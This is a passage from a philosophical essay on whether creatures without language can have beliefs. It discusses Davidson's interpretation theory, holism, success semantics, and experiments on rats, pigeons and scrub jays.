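Davidson wanted a theory that did not take the options as already understood. He proposed to start from one kind of evidence, namely which of two sentences an agent would rather have true. The interpreter does not yet know what either sentence means, and has to use many such preferences to work out the agent's degrees of belief, her desires and the meanings of her words together.

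Davidson's earlier method of radical interpretation began from the sentences that a speaker holds true. He came to think this was not enough, because much of what a sentence means depends on how strongly the speaker takes other sentences to support it, and the interpreter needs degrees of belief to measure that support. Preferring a sentence true, unlike holding it true, is also directly connected with action. Whether someone prefers one sentence true to another does not depend on how we describe the sentences, so the interpreter can collect evidence of these preferences without first drawing the fine distinctions he is trying to justify.

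Ramsey's method was unsuitable because it relies on bets, and an interpreter cannot tell that a sentence offers the agent a bet until he understands much of her language. Davidson instead used the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which does without bets and assigns both probabilities and desirabilities to propositions. Davidson replaced the propositions with uninterpreted sentences.

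We can think of a sentence's desirability as how welcome the news would be if it turned out true. A logical truth, such as "it will rain or it won't", gets 0 because it is no news at all. Jeffrey's central axiom covers two sentences s and t that the agent is certain are not both true, provided that she gives some probability to one or the other:

D(s or t) = w × D(s) + (1 − w) × D(t), where w = P(s) / (P(s) + P(t))

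Here D is desirability and P is the agent's degree of belief. The desirability of "s or t" is therefore an average of the two desirabilities, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each sentence is. If t is the negation of s, then "s or t" is a logical truth, so the left side is 0 and w is simply P(s). Rearranging gives

P(s) = 1 / (1 − D(s)/D(not-s))

Suppose a farmer gives "it will rain" a desirability of 1 and "it will not rain" a desirability of −3. The formula gives her a degree of belief in rain of 3/4. This makes sense, because someone who already expected rain would find rain mildly good news and a dry day much worse news.

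To use this formula, the interpreter must know which word means "not". Davidson's procedure for getting that far, and then further, is roughly this.

1. It follows from the axiom that a sentence and its negation cannot both be more desirable than a logical truth. The interpreter looks for an expression joining two sentences whose effect on the agent's preferences always fits this pattern. Davidson shows that, given some variation in her preferences, the expression can only mean "not both". Logicians can define "not", "and" and "or" from "not both", so the interpreter can now find the words for these as well.
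2. The interpreter uses Jeffrey's formulas to work out how probable and how desirable the agent takes every sentence to be.
3. Patterns among the sentences she believes reveal her words for "all", "some" and "is the same as". For example, someone who believes "a is the same as b" and "a is F" will also believe "b is F".
4. The interpreter watches which events change her degrees of belief. If she becomes confident of a sentence whenever the coffee is ready, it probably means that the coffee is ready.
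5. For words further removed from observation, he looks at what she counts as evidence for what.

Step 3 depends on replacing one term with another that refers to the same thing, and this fails in opaque sentences. Davidson admits this and sets the problem aside. His sketch therefore leaves out reports like "Oedipus wants to marry his mother", although an interpreter who already understood the rest of the language would be much better able to interpret them.

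Framing effects cause more trouble, because the interpreter identifies the word for "not" by assuming that logically equivalent sentences are equally desirable to the agent. The two descriptions of the sure program are not equivalent by logic alone, since deriving one from the other requires the figure of 600 and some subtraction. But if people can value an outcome differently under descriptions they know to be equivalent, they may not fit the pattern the method needs. The interpreter could treat such cases as lapses from rationality, which Davidson's principle of charity permits, or decide that the sentences differ in meaning after all. If Bermúdez is right about Agamemnon, neither response is quite correct.

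### What remains open, and for whom

Even when everything goes well, an agent's preferences do not fully determine her degrees of belief. The farmer's preferences fit a degree of belief in rain of 3/4 with desirabilities of 1 and −3, but also a degree of belief of 9/10 with desirabilities of 1 and −9. If the interpreter adjusts the numbers for all her other sentences to match, the two accounts predict the same preferences, as long as no sentence in the first account has a desirability as low as −5. Davidson thought this looseness appropriate because meaning is loose in a similar way. A change in what we take someone's words to mean can make up for a change in what we take her to believe. But being 75 percent sure of rain looks like a different state of mind from being 90 percent sure, so the comparison with Celsius and Fahrenheit is less convincing here.

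A dog cannot even supply the evidence for the first step, because it has no sentences to prefer true. Recording which of two bowls the dog would rather have does not provide a substitute, because Jeffrey's axiom applies to items that have negations and that combine with "or", and a bowl of beef has no negation. If a researcher described the outcomes in his own sentences, such as "the dog gets the beef" and "the dog does not get the beef", he would be choosing the propositions himself, which Davidson's method was supposed to avoid.

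Davidson called his procedure a conceptual exercise, meant to show how belief, desire and meaning depend on one another. He did not claim that anyone actually learns to understand other people this way. The exercise gives a good reason to accept claim (a), that without speech we cannot tell which fine-grained attitude a creature has, at least if we have only its choices to go on. It does not rule out other methods. Sentences are useful to the interpreter because the same words recur in new combinations, so each preference helps him test his interpretation of the others. Decision theory cannot settle whether anything in the behavior of a speechless creature has enough structure to allow similar tests.

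## Whether one belief requires many others

Someone who says the dog believes the cat went up the oak can respond to the substitution argument by declining to say how the dog thinks of the oak. They can claim only that the oak is the tree the dog thinks the cat went up. Davidson's next argument in "Rational Animals" threatens this defense too. It relies on holism, the claim that a belief has its content only through its links to many other beliefs.

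### The argument from holism

Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, illustrates holism with the belief that there is a gun in the desk drawer. We would not attribute this belief to a woman unless we also took her to believe that guns are artifacts that fire bullets, that desks are solid, and that drawers open and have space inside. Without such beliefs, Ludwig says, she would not have the concepts of a gun, a desk and a drawer. She also needs beliefs about this particular desk, for instance that it is bigger than its drawer. We leave these beliefs unstated, but if she had none of them, we would no longer know what she was supposed to believe about the gun.

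Davidson applies the same reasoning to the dog. To think of the oak as a tree, the dog would need many general beliefs about trees, for instance that they grow in soil, take up water, have leaves or needles, and can burn. Davidson says there is no fixed list of required beliefs, so someone can have the concept of a tree without knowing that trees burn. But if a creature has hardly any such beliefs, we have no reason to say that its belief is about a tree.

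The network also includes beliefs about the occasion, such as that the cat seen running a moment ago is still nearby. These beliefs are logically connected. Someone who believes that the cat is up the oak, and that a cat cannot be in two trees at once, has to give up the idea that it is up the maple. Davidson infers that anyone with a single belief must have "a largely correct logic". Hoping or fearing that the cat went up the oak requires the same background, so the argument also applies to desires and emotions.

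Davidson thinks that whatever belief we first attribute to a dog, we soon find that it would need further beliefs that we have no idea how to check for. On his view, we are justified in attributing even one belief only if we have good reason to think that the creature's behavior has a very complex pattern. Without such a pattern there is no belief, and he thinks that only the behavior of creatures with language has it.

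Opacity alone raises a doubt about which of several beliefs the dog has, and we can still be sure that it has one of them. But if every candidate requires a network of beliefs that the dog lacks, it has none of them. Transparent reports no longer help either, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. They leave open how the dog thinks of a thing, but we can make them only if we know which thing it is thinking of. Davidson thinks we are not entitled to say that the dog's belief is about a cat unless the dog has many beliefs about cats, such as that they are solid, last through changes and move about freely. Otherwise, its belief might as well be about the surface of a cat, or a stage in a cat's history.

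If the argument fully succeeds, it establishes claim (c), that creatures without speech have no beliefs or desires at all. Most of the dispute about holism is over whether it establishes this or only the weaker claim Davidson concedes, that such creatures probably can't have *much* thought.

### Stich's bone and Dennett's answer

Stich's argument that a dog is too ignorant of bones to have beliefs about them rests on a similar claim about how we assign content. Stich says we are comfortable saying exactly what someone believes only if we can assume they have a broad network of related beliefs structured much like ours. He credits Davidson with a version of this claim and quotes an example from "Thought and Talk". We say that some ancient people believed the earth was flat, but if they had no idea that the earth is one of several large, cool bodies circling a hot star, it is not certain that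 they were thinking about the earth.

Davidson requires a background of true beliefs, while Stich requires a background of beliefs that we share. For people, these requirements are nearly equivalent, provided that most of what we believe is true. But a dog might have many true beliefs that no human has, for example about how the smell of a buried bone changes overnight. Those beliefs would help meet Davidson's requirement but not Stich's.

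Stich did not think his requirement settled whether animals have beliefs. If it did, whether a creature counted as a believer would depend on how closely it resembled us, and he thought a mature science of behavior would not use that distinction. He expected that if anyone rebuilt the concept of belief to suit scientific psychology, content would be one of the first things they dropped.

Daniel Dennett's less drastic answer is to keep attributing content but stop requiring it to be precise. On his view, a creature has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We make these predictions using that-clauses, whose precision comes from our language, so we have no reason to expect an equally precise state in the dog. "There is a bone in the yard" then roughly describes what the dog believes, and that may be enough to explain why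 it digs where it does.

Imprecise content is still content because it excludes some possibilities. A forecast of "some rain later" is imprecise, but a dry day makes it false. If the dog digs and the hole is empty, the dog was wrong, whatever exactly it expected to find. In a harder case, from Fellows's *Animal Belief*, a dog rushes up to a bone-shaped piece of plastic on the lawn. A woman who thought there was a bone on the lawn would simply have been mistaken. The dog may have been mistaken too, or it may have been right that there was something there of the kind it likes to chew. Fellows denies that the dog believes there is a bone there, but allows that the best explanation of its rush may be that it initially believed so.

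People's beliefs can be unclear in the same way. When a two-year-old points at a wolf and calls it a dog, she may have made a mistake or she may have a wider concept than ours, and possibly nothing settles which. We do not conclude that she believes nothing about the wolf. So Dennett's answer seems right as a reply to Stich. It is less effective against Davidson, who could accept that content is often rough but insist that even rough content requires a network of other beliefs.

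Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, list Stich, Davidson and Dennett as arguing that animals have no beliefs because they have no language. Only Davidson fits this description well. Stich ends by borrowing his young son's verdict that animals have beliefs "a little bit". Dennett reserves only "opinions" for speakers, meaning beliefs that someone has put into a sentence and accepted as true.

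### How large the network has to be

Davidson's examples make his requirement look harder for a dog to meet than it is. One of them is the belief that trees burn, which is of no use to a dog. People thought about cats for thousands of years before anyone classified them as mammals, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021), in explaining his argument, gives the belief that cats are mammals as an example of what thinking about a cat involves.

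A dog's behavior around trees suggests different links. It runs around a trunk rather than into it, goes back to the same tree the next day, and barks up at a cat it can't reach. If beliefs explain this behavior, they form a small network: the thing is solid, it stays where it is, and cats can go up it but dogs can't. These beliefs can also affect one another. In Stich's sketch of how beliefs and desires work, a hungry dog that believes there is a meaty bone in the next room may want to go there, but not if it also believes it would get a severe shock. The dog's concept of the thing in the yard is presumably not our concept of a tree, since it might cover telephone poles as well. But to reach claim (c), Davidson has to show that the dog has no concept of the thing at all, not just that it lacks ours.

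He would answer that a creature can tell things apart, learn, and generalize from old cases to new ones without believing anything. He may be right, but his reason is that such a creature need not grasp the difference between what it believes and what is true, and that has nothing to do with the size of its network of beliefs.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued against holism itself in a 1992 book. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their argument starts from the claim that no two people share all, or nearly all, of their background beliefs about any subject. If a belief depended on the whole of that background, no two people could have beliefs about the same thing. A forester and her daughter, for example, could not disagree about whether an oak is dying, because they would not both be thinking about the oak. Since people do disagree about such things, Fodor and Lepore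 concluded that this kind of holism is false.

Davidson can reply that he never required everyone to have the same network of beliefs. The forester and her daughter can both think about the oak against different backgrounds, as long as each has plenty of beliefs about trees. Fodor and Lepore themselves distinguished the claim that anyone with a given belief must have some others from the claim that there are particular other beliefs that everyone with the given belief must share. Only the second claim threatens the possibility of disagreement between people, and Davidson's remark that there is no fixed list commits him only to the first.

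But this reply weakens Davidson's case against animal beliefs. If no particular belief about trees is required, a dog's ignorance of soil and water doesn't stop it from having beliefs about trees. The dog only needs enough relevant beliefs, and Davidson doesn't say how many are enough.

On Fodor's own theory, a concept gets its content from a causal connection with the things it applies to, so a creature could in principle have one belief about trees and no others. This seems too permissive. Somebody who claims to believe that the cat is up the oak, but does not see that the cat is therefore off the ground, has not understood the claim. Ludwig similarly says that we don't attribute a concept to people who cannot recognize the simplest inferences that depend on it. Some network of beliefs does seem necessary, though perhaps only a small one.

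Speakers can sometimes have beliefs about things they know little about. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet he could have beliefs about elms because he used the word as other English speakers do and could rely on people who knew more for the details. A dog cannot rely on others in this way. So language may let speakers hold a belief without holding many related ones, but it does not follow that creatures without language can't have those related beliefs.

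Children raise a further difficulty for the view that the network must be large. If one belief requires many, a child cannot acquire her first beliefs one at a time, and she presumably goes through a period when she has only part of a network. Davidson recognized this problem in "The Emergence of Thought" (1997), where he argued that we have no vocabulary for describing the early stages of an infant's development into a child with beliefs. Parents, though, manage with ordinary vocabulary. They say that a one-year-old thinks the ball is under the sofa, without meaning that she could explain what a sofa is.

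In *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, Glock accepts that beliefs depend on one another but denies that this excludes animals from having simple thoughts, because a simple thought needs only simple links to other beliefs. To think that the cat is up there, a dog might need to connect the cat with movement and with places it cannot reach, but it would not need to know any botany. This seems the most reasonable reading of what holism requires, and on this reading holism alone does not support claim (c).

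### Maps and diagrams

Someone who accepts small networks need not think that they consist of sentences, whether spoken or in an inner code. Sentences are the most familiar things that have the logical relations Davidson stressed between beliefs, but contents can be connected in other ways. Suppose we draw a map with a house, an oak 20 meters north of it, and a maple 10 meters east of the oak. The map then also shows that the maple is about 22 meters from the house and that the oak is closer, though nobody added these facts separately. If we move the oak, its distance from everything else on the map changes at once.

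Elisabeth Camp argues that some animals think with representations of roughly this sort. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that these animals can recombine the parts of a representation and can use it when the thing it represents is not in front of them. She counts this as thinking with concepts, but denies that the representations have the structure of propositions.

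One of Camp's examples is baboons. A female baboon usually ranks just below her mother, and whole families rank above or below other families, so a baboon has to keep track of rank and kinship together. Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth, who studied wild baboons in Botswana, took this knowledge as evidence for an inner language. Camp replies that a branching diagram, something like a family tree, could hold the same information. The contents of such a diagram depend on one another, as they do on a map, so moving one family below another moves all its members too.

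Michael Rescorla uses maps to explain a case that looks like logical reasoning. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus described a hunting dog that loses sight of its quarry and comes to a place where three roads meet. It sniffs at two of them, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. The dog seems to have reasoned that the quarry took one of the three roads and, since it did not take the first or the second, it took the third. Such reasoning would require symbols for "or" and "not".

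On Rescorla's account, the dog needs only three maps, each with the quarry on a different road, and a degree of confidence in each map. None of the maps contains an "or" or a "not". Suppose the dog starts equally confident in all three, and that when a scent is present, it misses it one time in ten. When it sniffs at a road and smells nothing, Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising degrees of belief, cuts the weight of the corresponding map to a tenth. After the dog smells nothing on two roads, the weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 1. Dividing by their total of 1.2 gives the third map a confidence of about 83 percent, and the dog runs down that road.

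Chrysippus's dog is fictional, so it is not evidence of how real dogs think. Rescorla's explanation shows that an animal could act on connected information without anything like sentences, and that behaving like Chrysippus's dog would not prove that an animal could reason logically.

Maps cannot represent everything that sentences can. A mark on a map shows that a particular thing is in a particular place, and it is hard to see how a map could show that all trees need water, or that the cat will come down if the dog leaves. Even a blank space can show that no cat is there only if the map marks every cat. The general beliefs that Davidson said the dog would need are among the hardest to represent on a map.

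### A difference of degree and a difference of kind

Beliefs can have more or fewer links to other beliefs. A forester's belief about the oak has far more than a dog's, so its content is more definite and she can draw more conclusions from it. Ludwig observes that "agent" is a vague word, and that our use of it does not fix how much coherence a creature must have to count as one. Davidson allowed for borderline cases, but he also said that holism makes the distinction between having some attitudes and having none "dramatic". This does not follow, because if beliefs come only in sets, there is a gap between having no set and having the smallest possible one, but the smallest one could be far smaller than a human being's.

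Holism better supports a difference in kind between believers, based on the form their beliefs take. If dogs think only with maps and diagrams, more maps will not give them the belief that all trees need water, because that belief is connected to others by logical relations that no map can supply. This difference alone would not make a public language necessary for such beliefs, since Fodor's inner code could supply the same logical relations to a creature that never spoke.

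## How finely experiments can fix an animal's beliefs and desires

Suppose a dog has learned to pick a red cup over a blue one, and the red cup has always stood on the left and held a piece of beef. The dog may be going for the red cup, the cup on the left or the cup with beef in it, and repeating the same trial would not show which. Jonathan Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, argues more generally that nobody can interpret a single episode of behavior, and that we have to see how an animal responds to whole classes of sensory input.

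### Crossed trials

A researcher can learn more about what guides the dog's choice by varying the cup's color, its side and the location of the beef separately. The last three columns of the table show which cup the dog will pick if it follows only the color, only the side or only the beef.

| Trial | Left cup | Right cup | Color | Side | Beef |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | red, beef | blue, empty | left | left | left |
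| 1 | blue, beef | red, empty | right | left | left |
| 2 | blue, empty | red, beef | right | left | right |
| 3 | red, empty | blue, beef | left | left | right |

Any two of the three new trials are enough to tell the rules apart. If the dog follows the beef, the researcher can then test how it finds the beef. She might seal the cups to block the smell, or fill them behind a screen so the dog cannot watch.

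Now suppose the dog's master, Mr. Smith, fills one cup and a stranger fills the other. If the dog goes to Mr. Smith's cup regardless of its color, position and contents, it matters to the dog who filled the cup. But we still cannot say whether the dog thinks of "the cup my master filled" or "the cup Mr. Smith filled". A trial can separate these descriptions only if one cup fits the first and the other fits the second, which is impossible as long as Mr. Smith is the dog's master.

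If Mr. Smith gave the dog to Mrs. Jones and each of them then filled a cup, the dog's choice of cup would not show how it had thought of Mr. Smith before. It might pick his cup because it still takes him for its master, or hers because it has learned to prefer her since the move.

Crossed trials work better with descriptions closer to a dog's life, such as "the one who feeds it", "the one with that smell" or "the one who comes in when the key turns". A stranger could wear Mr. Smith's coat, fill the bowl or borrow the key, and the dog's reactions would show which of these cues it relies on. Some dogs growl at their master when he puts on a mask and greet him when he takes it off. Such a dog wants to greet Mr. Smith but does not want to greet the man in the mask, although they are the same man. This is a small version of Oedipus's mistake. It shows that the substitution argument relies on too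 strong an assumption, namely that a creature without speech never gives evidence favoring one description of a thing over another.

Crossed trials alone do not answer Davidson's point that a creature can tell things apart without believing anything about them.

### Stating a content without the animal's words

Even when we know what an animal responds to, we need a rule for turning this into a that-clause. In *Thinking Without Words* (2003), José Luis Bermúdez proposes success semantics, which develops an idea of Frank Ramsey's. On this rule, a belief's content is the condition under which the action it guides succeeds, and an action succeeds if it satisfies the desire behind it. When the dog wants beef and goes to the red cup, it succeeds if there is beef in the cup, so it believes that there is beef in the cup. The rule also explains error. Malcolm's dog wanted the cat and ran to the oak,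 which could succeed only if the cat was there, so the dog falsely believed that it was.

To apply the rule, we must already know what the animal wants. If the dog wanted a cup to chew, going to the red one would succeed whether or not the beef was there. Bennett (1991) points to the same difficulty in *How to read minds in behavior*, and it also arose with the woman with the umbrella. Experimenters can partly avoid it by changing what an animal wants without changing what it has learned.

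Success also depends on conditions that we do not want to include in the animal's beliefs. The dog, for example, gets its beef only if nobody has glued the cup shut. Bermúdez's rule therefore needs some limit on which conditions count, and crossed trials can help set one by showing which conditions affect what the animal does.

However, this rule cannot distinguish a belief about the dog's master from a belief about Mr. Smith, because going to the cup that the dog's master filled succeeds in just the same circumstances as going to the cup that Mr. Smith filled. Success semantics therefore gives us only a transparent report of what the dog believes. This is useful against claim (c), that creatures without speech have no beliefs, but it does not answer claim (a), that we cannot tell which fine-grained beliefs they have.

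Starzak and Newen think we should find out whether an animal has beliefs at all before asking what it believes. Their example is the piping plover, a small shorebird that may look as if it has beliefs. When a predator comes near its nest, the plover pretends to have a broken wing, leads the predator away and then flies off. Plovers can learn that a particular person is harmless, but once a plover has classified something as a predator near the nest, it has only this one response. Its information is tied to that behavior, whereas a belief can combine with many other beliefs and desires, so it leads to different actions on different occasions. Someone who believes that the sun is shining may go to the beach for a tan or stay home for fear of skin cancer.

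Starzak and Newen set three conditions for belief:

- The animal has states that carry information without dictating a response, and these can combine with one another and with different desires.
- The states have parts, typically standing for objects and their properties.
- The animal takes in new information, groups it with what it already knows about the same thing, and adjusts its states when the evidence changes.

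All three come in degrees, so a state can be more or less like a belief. In one of their examples, a rat in a maze with eight arms can learn that if it finds ordinary food in arm 2 in the morning, it will find chocolate in arm 7 at midday. They take the rat's state to have separate parts for the kind of food, the place and the time, because the rat can quickly learn new combinations.

Starzak and Newen's conditions give a reason to treat the rat differently from Davidson's heat-seeking missile, which uses information about heat only to steer. But the contents they attribute are less exact than they sound, because they say that reports of belief need only be approximately right, even for people. If Davy comes home crying after his first day with Ms. Sanchez, his mother can explain this by saying he thinks the new Mexican teacher is too strict, even though he has no idea that she is Mexican.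 They add that how we understand a report depends on the kind of creature it is about. For example, we can say that a three-year-old believes Uncle Bob is coming tomorrow, though the child may not know what an uncle is.

Both points seem right about how we talk. But the report about Davy is transparent, and we can give a more exact one by asking him what he thinks of Ms. Sanchez. With the rat, the approximate report may be the best we can give.

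### When an action comes from a belief and a desire

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a stricter test, which applies to single actions. Under their test, an animal acts because of a belief and a desire only if its action depends rationally on both. The belief has to be instrumental, that is, about what the action will bring about. The animal should change what it does if a researcher changes either what the action leads to or how much the animal wants the result.

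The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that no single experiment can refute a claim about an animal's beliefs, because we can always revise some other assumption instead. They also thought the test took too little account of how animals evolved and live. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) accept the first point. They worry that people find it natural to explain almost anything by beliefs and desires, even a sunflower turning toward the light, so we need a way to tell when such explanations are wrong.

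Their best example of an action that fails is a pigeon pecking at a spot that has always signaled food. The researchers change the arrangement so that each peck cancels the food. The pigeon pecks, gets nothing, and eventually stops. Food then follows the signal again, and the pigeon resumes pecking. One bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Allen and Bekoff had suggested that an animal in this position might get food often enough to go on believing that its action worked. Chicks that kept running toward a food bowl under a similar arrangement still reached food about 30 percent of the time. But the pigeon resumes pecking because it has just got food *without* pecking, the opposite of what we would expect if it held that belief.

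The pigeon may well expect food when it sees the signal. The cycle rules out only the explanation that it pecks because it thinks pecking brings the food. Pecking at a sign of food would have looked sensible to anyone who had watched the pigeon before the change. Heyes and Dickinson answer Allen and Bekoff's second point by arguing that evolution makes much unthinking behavior look sensible in the conditions where it evolved, so the informative tests are those in which the usual response no longer works.

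### Rats that go off their food

Rats pressing a lever can pass both parts of the test. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and also gave them another kind whether they pressed or not. They then used injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats sick, to give one group an aversion to the food it had worked for and a control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it delivered nothing. The rats averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group.

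Because no food came during the test, the rats could not have learned from it that pressing now brought something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brought this food and that this food was bad. If they had been pressing out of habit at the sight of the lever, they would have kept pressing, as rats with such a habit often do even when they no longer like the food. The control group had also been sick, and further tests confirmed that its aversion was about as strong, so sickness alone had not put the rats off pressing.

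These results support a more precise description than "the rat wants food", because the rats treated two foods differently and linked each only to what had produced it. In the 1990s, Robert Rescorla showed this link more clearly with rats that could press a lever or pull a chain, one for pellets and the other for sugar solution. After he paired one of these foods with sickness, the rats cut back on the action that had earned it. But these experiments don't distinguish a desire for pellets from a desire for whatever has that taste. One could try to distinguish them by giving the rats a new food with the old taste.

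Later work showed that a rat's desires do not simply follow its needs. Dickinson and Gerard Dawson trained hungry rats to work for sugar solution, then tested them when they were thirsty instead. The rats changed how hard they worked only if they had previously been given both the solution and food pellets while thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson warn that a researcher who did not know this might see no change and wrongly conclude that the rats weren't acting on a desire.

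Sickness can work in the same way. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session and were then made sick with one injection of lithium chloride. If the solution had become a sign of sickness, the rats should have pressed less in the next test. They pressed less only if they had tasted the solution again in between, and presumably found that it now disgusted them. Rescorla's rats, however, had cut back after one bout of sickness without tasting the food again.

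Balleine and colleagues suspected that the difference lay in how close an action came to the food. They trained 16 thirsty rats to do two things in order, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain, and in one session rewarded the sequence with sugar solution. Eight rats got the injection right after the session, and the other eight got it six hours later, too late to spoil the taste. The next day, with no solution available, the first eight performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, letting rats taste the solution again reduced the first action but did not change the second.

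Balleine and colleagues conclude that the food's value, as the rat has experienced it, controls the earlier action, while a learned signal influences the later one more directly. If they are right, only the earlier action clearly fits Heyes and Dickinson's pattern of belief and desire. Yet the two actions usually came within a couple of seconds of each other, and an observer would naturally have explained both by saying that the rat wanted the sugar.

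### Scrub jays and old worms

Rats learn about levers over many trials, but the western scrub jay, a relative of the crow, remembers particular occasions on which it hid food. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson used this memory to test whether jays keep track of time. Jays prefer wax worms to peanuts, but only the worms rot. Each bird hid one food in one half of a tray of sand and, 120 hours later, hid the other food in the other half. Four hours after that it could search both halves, so the worms had been in the sand for either 4 or 124 hours, depending on which food it had hidden first. One group of birds had learned that old worms were rotten, while a second group had only ever dug up fresh ones, because the researchers replaced the old worms. Before each test the researchers removed all the food and changed the sand, so the birds could not see or smell what they had hidden.

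Of the five birds that had found rotten worms, four went first to the worm side after 4 hours, and all five went first to the peanut side after 124 hours. Every bird in the second group went first to the worm side both times, so the first group had not just forgotten where their worms were. The researchers had raised all the birds by hand, and the groups differed in what they had learned about worms, which partly answers Heyes and Dickinson's worry about behavior that only looks sensible because it evolved.

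Time is the most important part of the result. *Episodic memory in animals?*, a 2025 review, points out that remembering what is where may take no more than learned associations, since a rat can learn to press one lever for water and another for food. But the tests left some doubt about whether a jay thought of the worms as hidden long ago or as hidden before the peanuts, because both descriptions fitted the same worms, just as the red cup was also the cup on the left. The birds' early training made the second description less likely, because they had then hidden both foods one straight after the other. According to *Time in mind*, a 2026 review, a later experiment also showed that the jays were not going by how familiar the trays were.

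Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025), in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, distinguish the two descriptions more clearly. Their birds hid worms and pine nuts in back-to-back sessions, in either order, and came back after 4 or 76 hours. Since both foods had been hidden for almost the same time, a bird could not use the order to work out whether the worms were still good. It had to use how long it had been away, or something correlated with that, such as the number of nights.

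Worsfold and colleagues also address a criticism of the original design. Jays search almost compulsively, so a bird with only two places to look will search the peanut side if it is avoiding the worm side, even if it has no idea what the peanut side contains. Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis had suggested that the birds' memory of the worms might fade. Worsfold and colleagues therefore added two trays in which the birds had hidden nothing. If the memory had faded, the birds should have searched all four trays after a long delay, but if they remembered, they should have switched to the peanuts. The paper reports the same pattern as in 1998, but this is only modest support because just four of its 11 birds finished the training, and each took one test at each delay. With so few birds, one of the statistical comparisons could not have reached the usual threshold for significance however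 clear the result was.

In *What it means when animals have beliefs* (Ruhr-Universität Bochum, 2020), Starzak says the best explanation of the jays' behavior is a belief that the worms have spoiled, together with beliefs about where the other food is. "Spoiled" is a little more specific than the birds' choices justify. Clayton and Dickinson had a third group, whose worms always disappeared during long delays in training, as if another bird had stolen them. After 124 hours, only 29 percent of these birds went first to the peanut side, and the group showed no significant preference for either side. But the few that did go to the peanuts made the same first choice as the birds that had found rotten worms. The birds' different histories support saying that a bird from one group thinks its worms are rotten and a bird from the other thinks they are gone. Going to the peanuts succeeds in either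 case, though, so under success semantics both birds have the same belief, that there is nothing worth eating on the other side. We could separate *rotten* from *gone* by letting the birds trade anything they dug up for a peanut, because a bird that thought its worms were merely rotten would then have a reason to dig for them.

A jay can use what it remembers in more than one way. For example, if a rival watched it hide food, it later hides the food again somewhere else. Starzak and Newen accept that this flexibility has limits, and they call the jay's memories belief-like. Susan Hurley allows for such cases in *Making sense of animals*, where she argues that animals can have "islands of practical rationality", meaning that they can have reasons for what they do in one setting without being able to use the same information everywhere. If she is right, the jay's skill with worms is good evidence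 that it has beliefs about worms, but shows very little about the rest of its mind.

### Where crossed trials give out

Clayton and Dickinson gave their birds a new tray every time, so the birds were applying what they had learned to worms hidden in a place they had never searched before. A jay that does this may believe that worms rot, or it may have no general belief and only come to expect that each batch will be bad once enough time has passed. Either kind of bird would search in the same places in every trial described here. Similarly, Starzak and Newen's rat might grasp that chocolate follows ordinary food, or it might just come to expect chocolate each time it has found ordinary food. Starzak and Newen credit only older children with a full understanding of the conditional.

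According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers complain that people hold research on animals to a higher standard than research on humans and expect it to solve skeptical problems. The complaint is fair against anyone who demands that experiments rule out every possible description of a cup, because no finite number of trials could do that for humans either. But the difference between believing that worms rot and expecting one batch after another to rot is ordinary, and people mark it with the word "all". Someone may find a trial that reveals this difference in a jay. A bird with the general belief might give up on several old batches at once after finding that one had rotted, although a bird without it could learn to do the same.

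## Whether having beliefs requires knowing that beliefs can be false

Davidson admitted that opacity and holism do not establish claim (c), that creatures without speech have no beliefs or desires at all. In the last pages of "Rational Animals" he therefore gives a separate argument, which depends on whether an animal understands what a belief is, not on how finely we can describe its beliefs.

### The missing coin

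The argument has five steps.

1. Any creature that wants, fears or intends something also has beliefs.
2. Any creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. Having the concept of belief means grasping that beliefs can be true or false, and so that the way things are does not depend on what anyone believes.
4. Only a creature that communicates with others in a language can grasp this.
5. So a creature without language has no beliefs, and therefore no desires, fears or intentions either.

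In step 2, Davidson claims that a creature can have beliefs only if it has a belief about some belief. This is less demanding than it sounds, because he agrees that not all thinking is self-conscious, so people can still believe many things without thinking about those beliefs.

Davidson supports this with an example in which he believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. A creature without beliefs might be startled, he says, but it could not be surprised. To be surprised, he must notice a contrast between what he believed before and what he believes now, and so come to believe that his earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. He adds that nobody could have enough beliefs to count as a believer without being open to some surprises of this kind.

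Roskies welcomes the appeal to surprise because it seems to let behavior other than speech count as evidence. Davidson's response to a story by the philosopher Donald Weiss makes this less clear. Weiss imagined Arthur, a superdog from another planet who hatches alone on Earth while people watch him through one-way mirrors. Arthur heats and hammers a piece of unfamiliar metal, but it won't bend. He tries again, paces, and sits still for fifteen minutes. Then he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss thought this was strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his beliefs. Davidson agrees that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs about his beliefs, but objects that Weiss's description begs the question. On Davidson's view, Arthur cannot be surprised, whatever he does, because he has never communicated with anyone. We would therefore have to settle whether a creature has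 a language before we could call its behavior surprise, so surprise could not serve as an independent test.

### Changing one's mind without noticing

John Searle, Michael Tye and Peter Carruthers all reject step 2. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they agree with Davidson that beliefs are states that a creature revises in light of evidence, but deny that the creature has to be aware of revising them.

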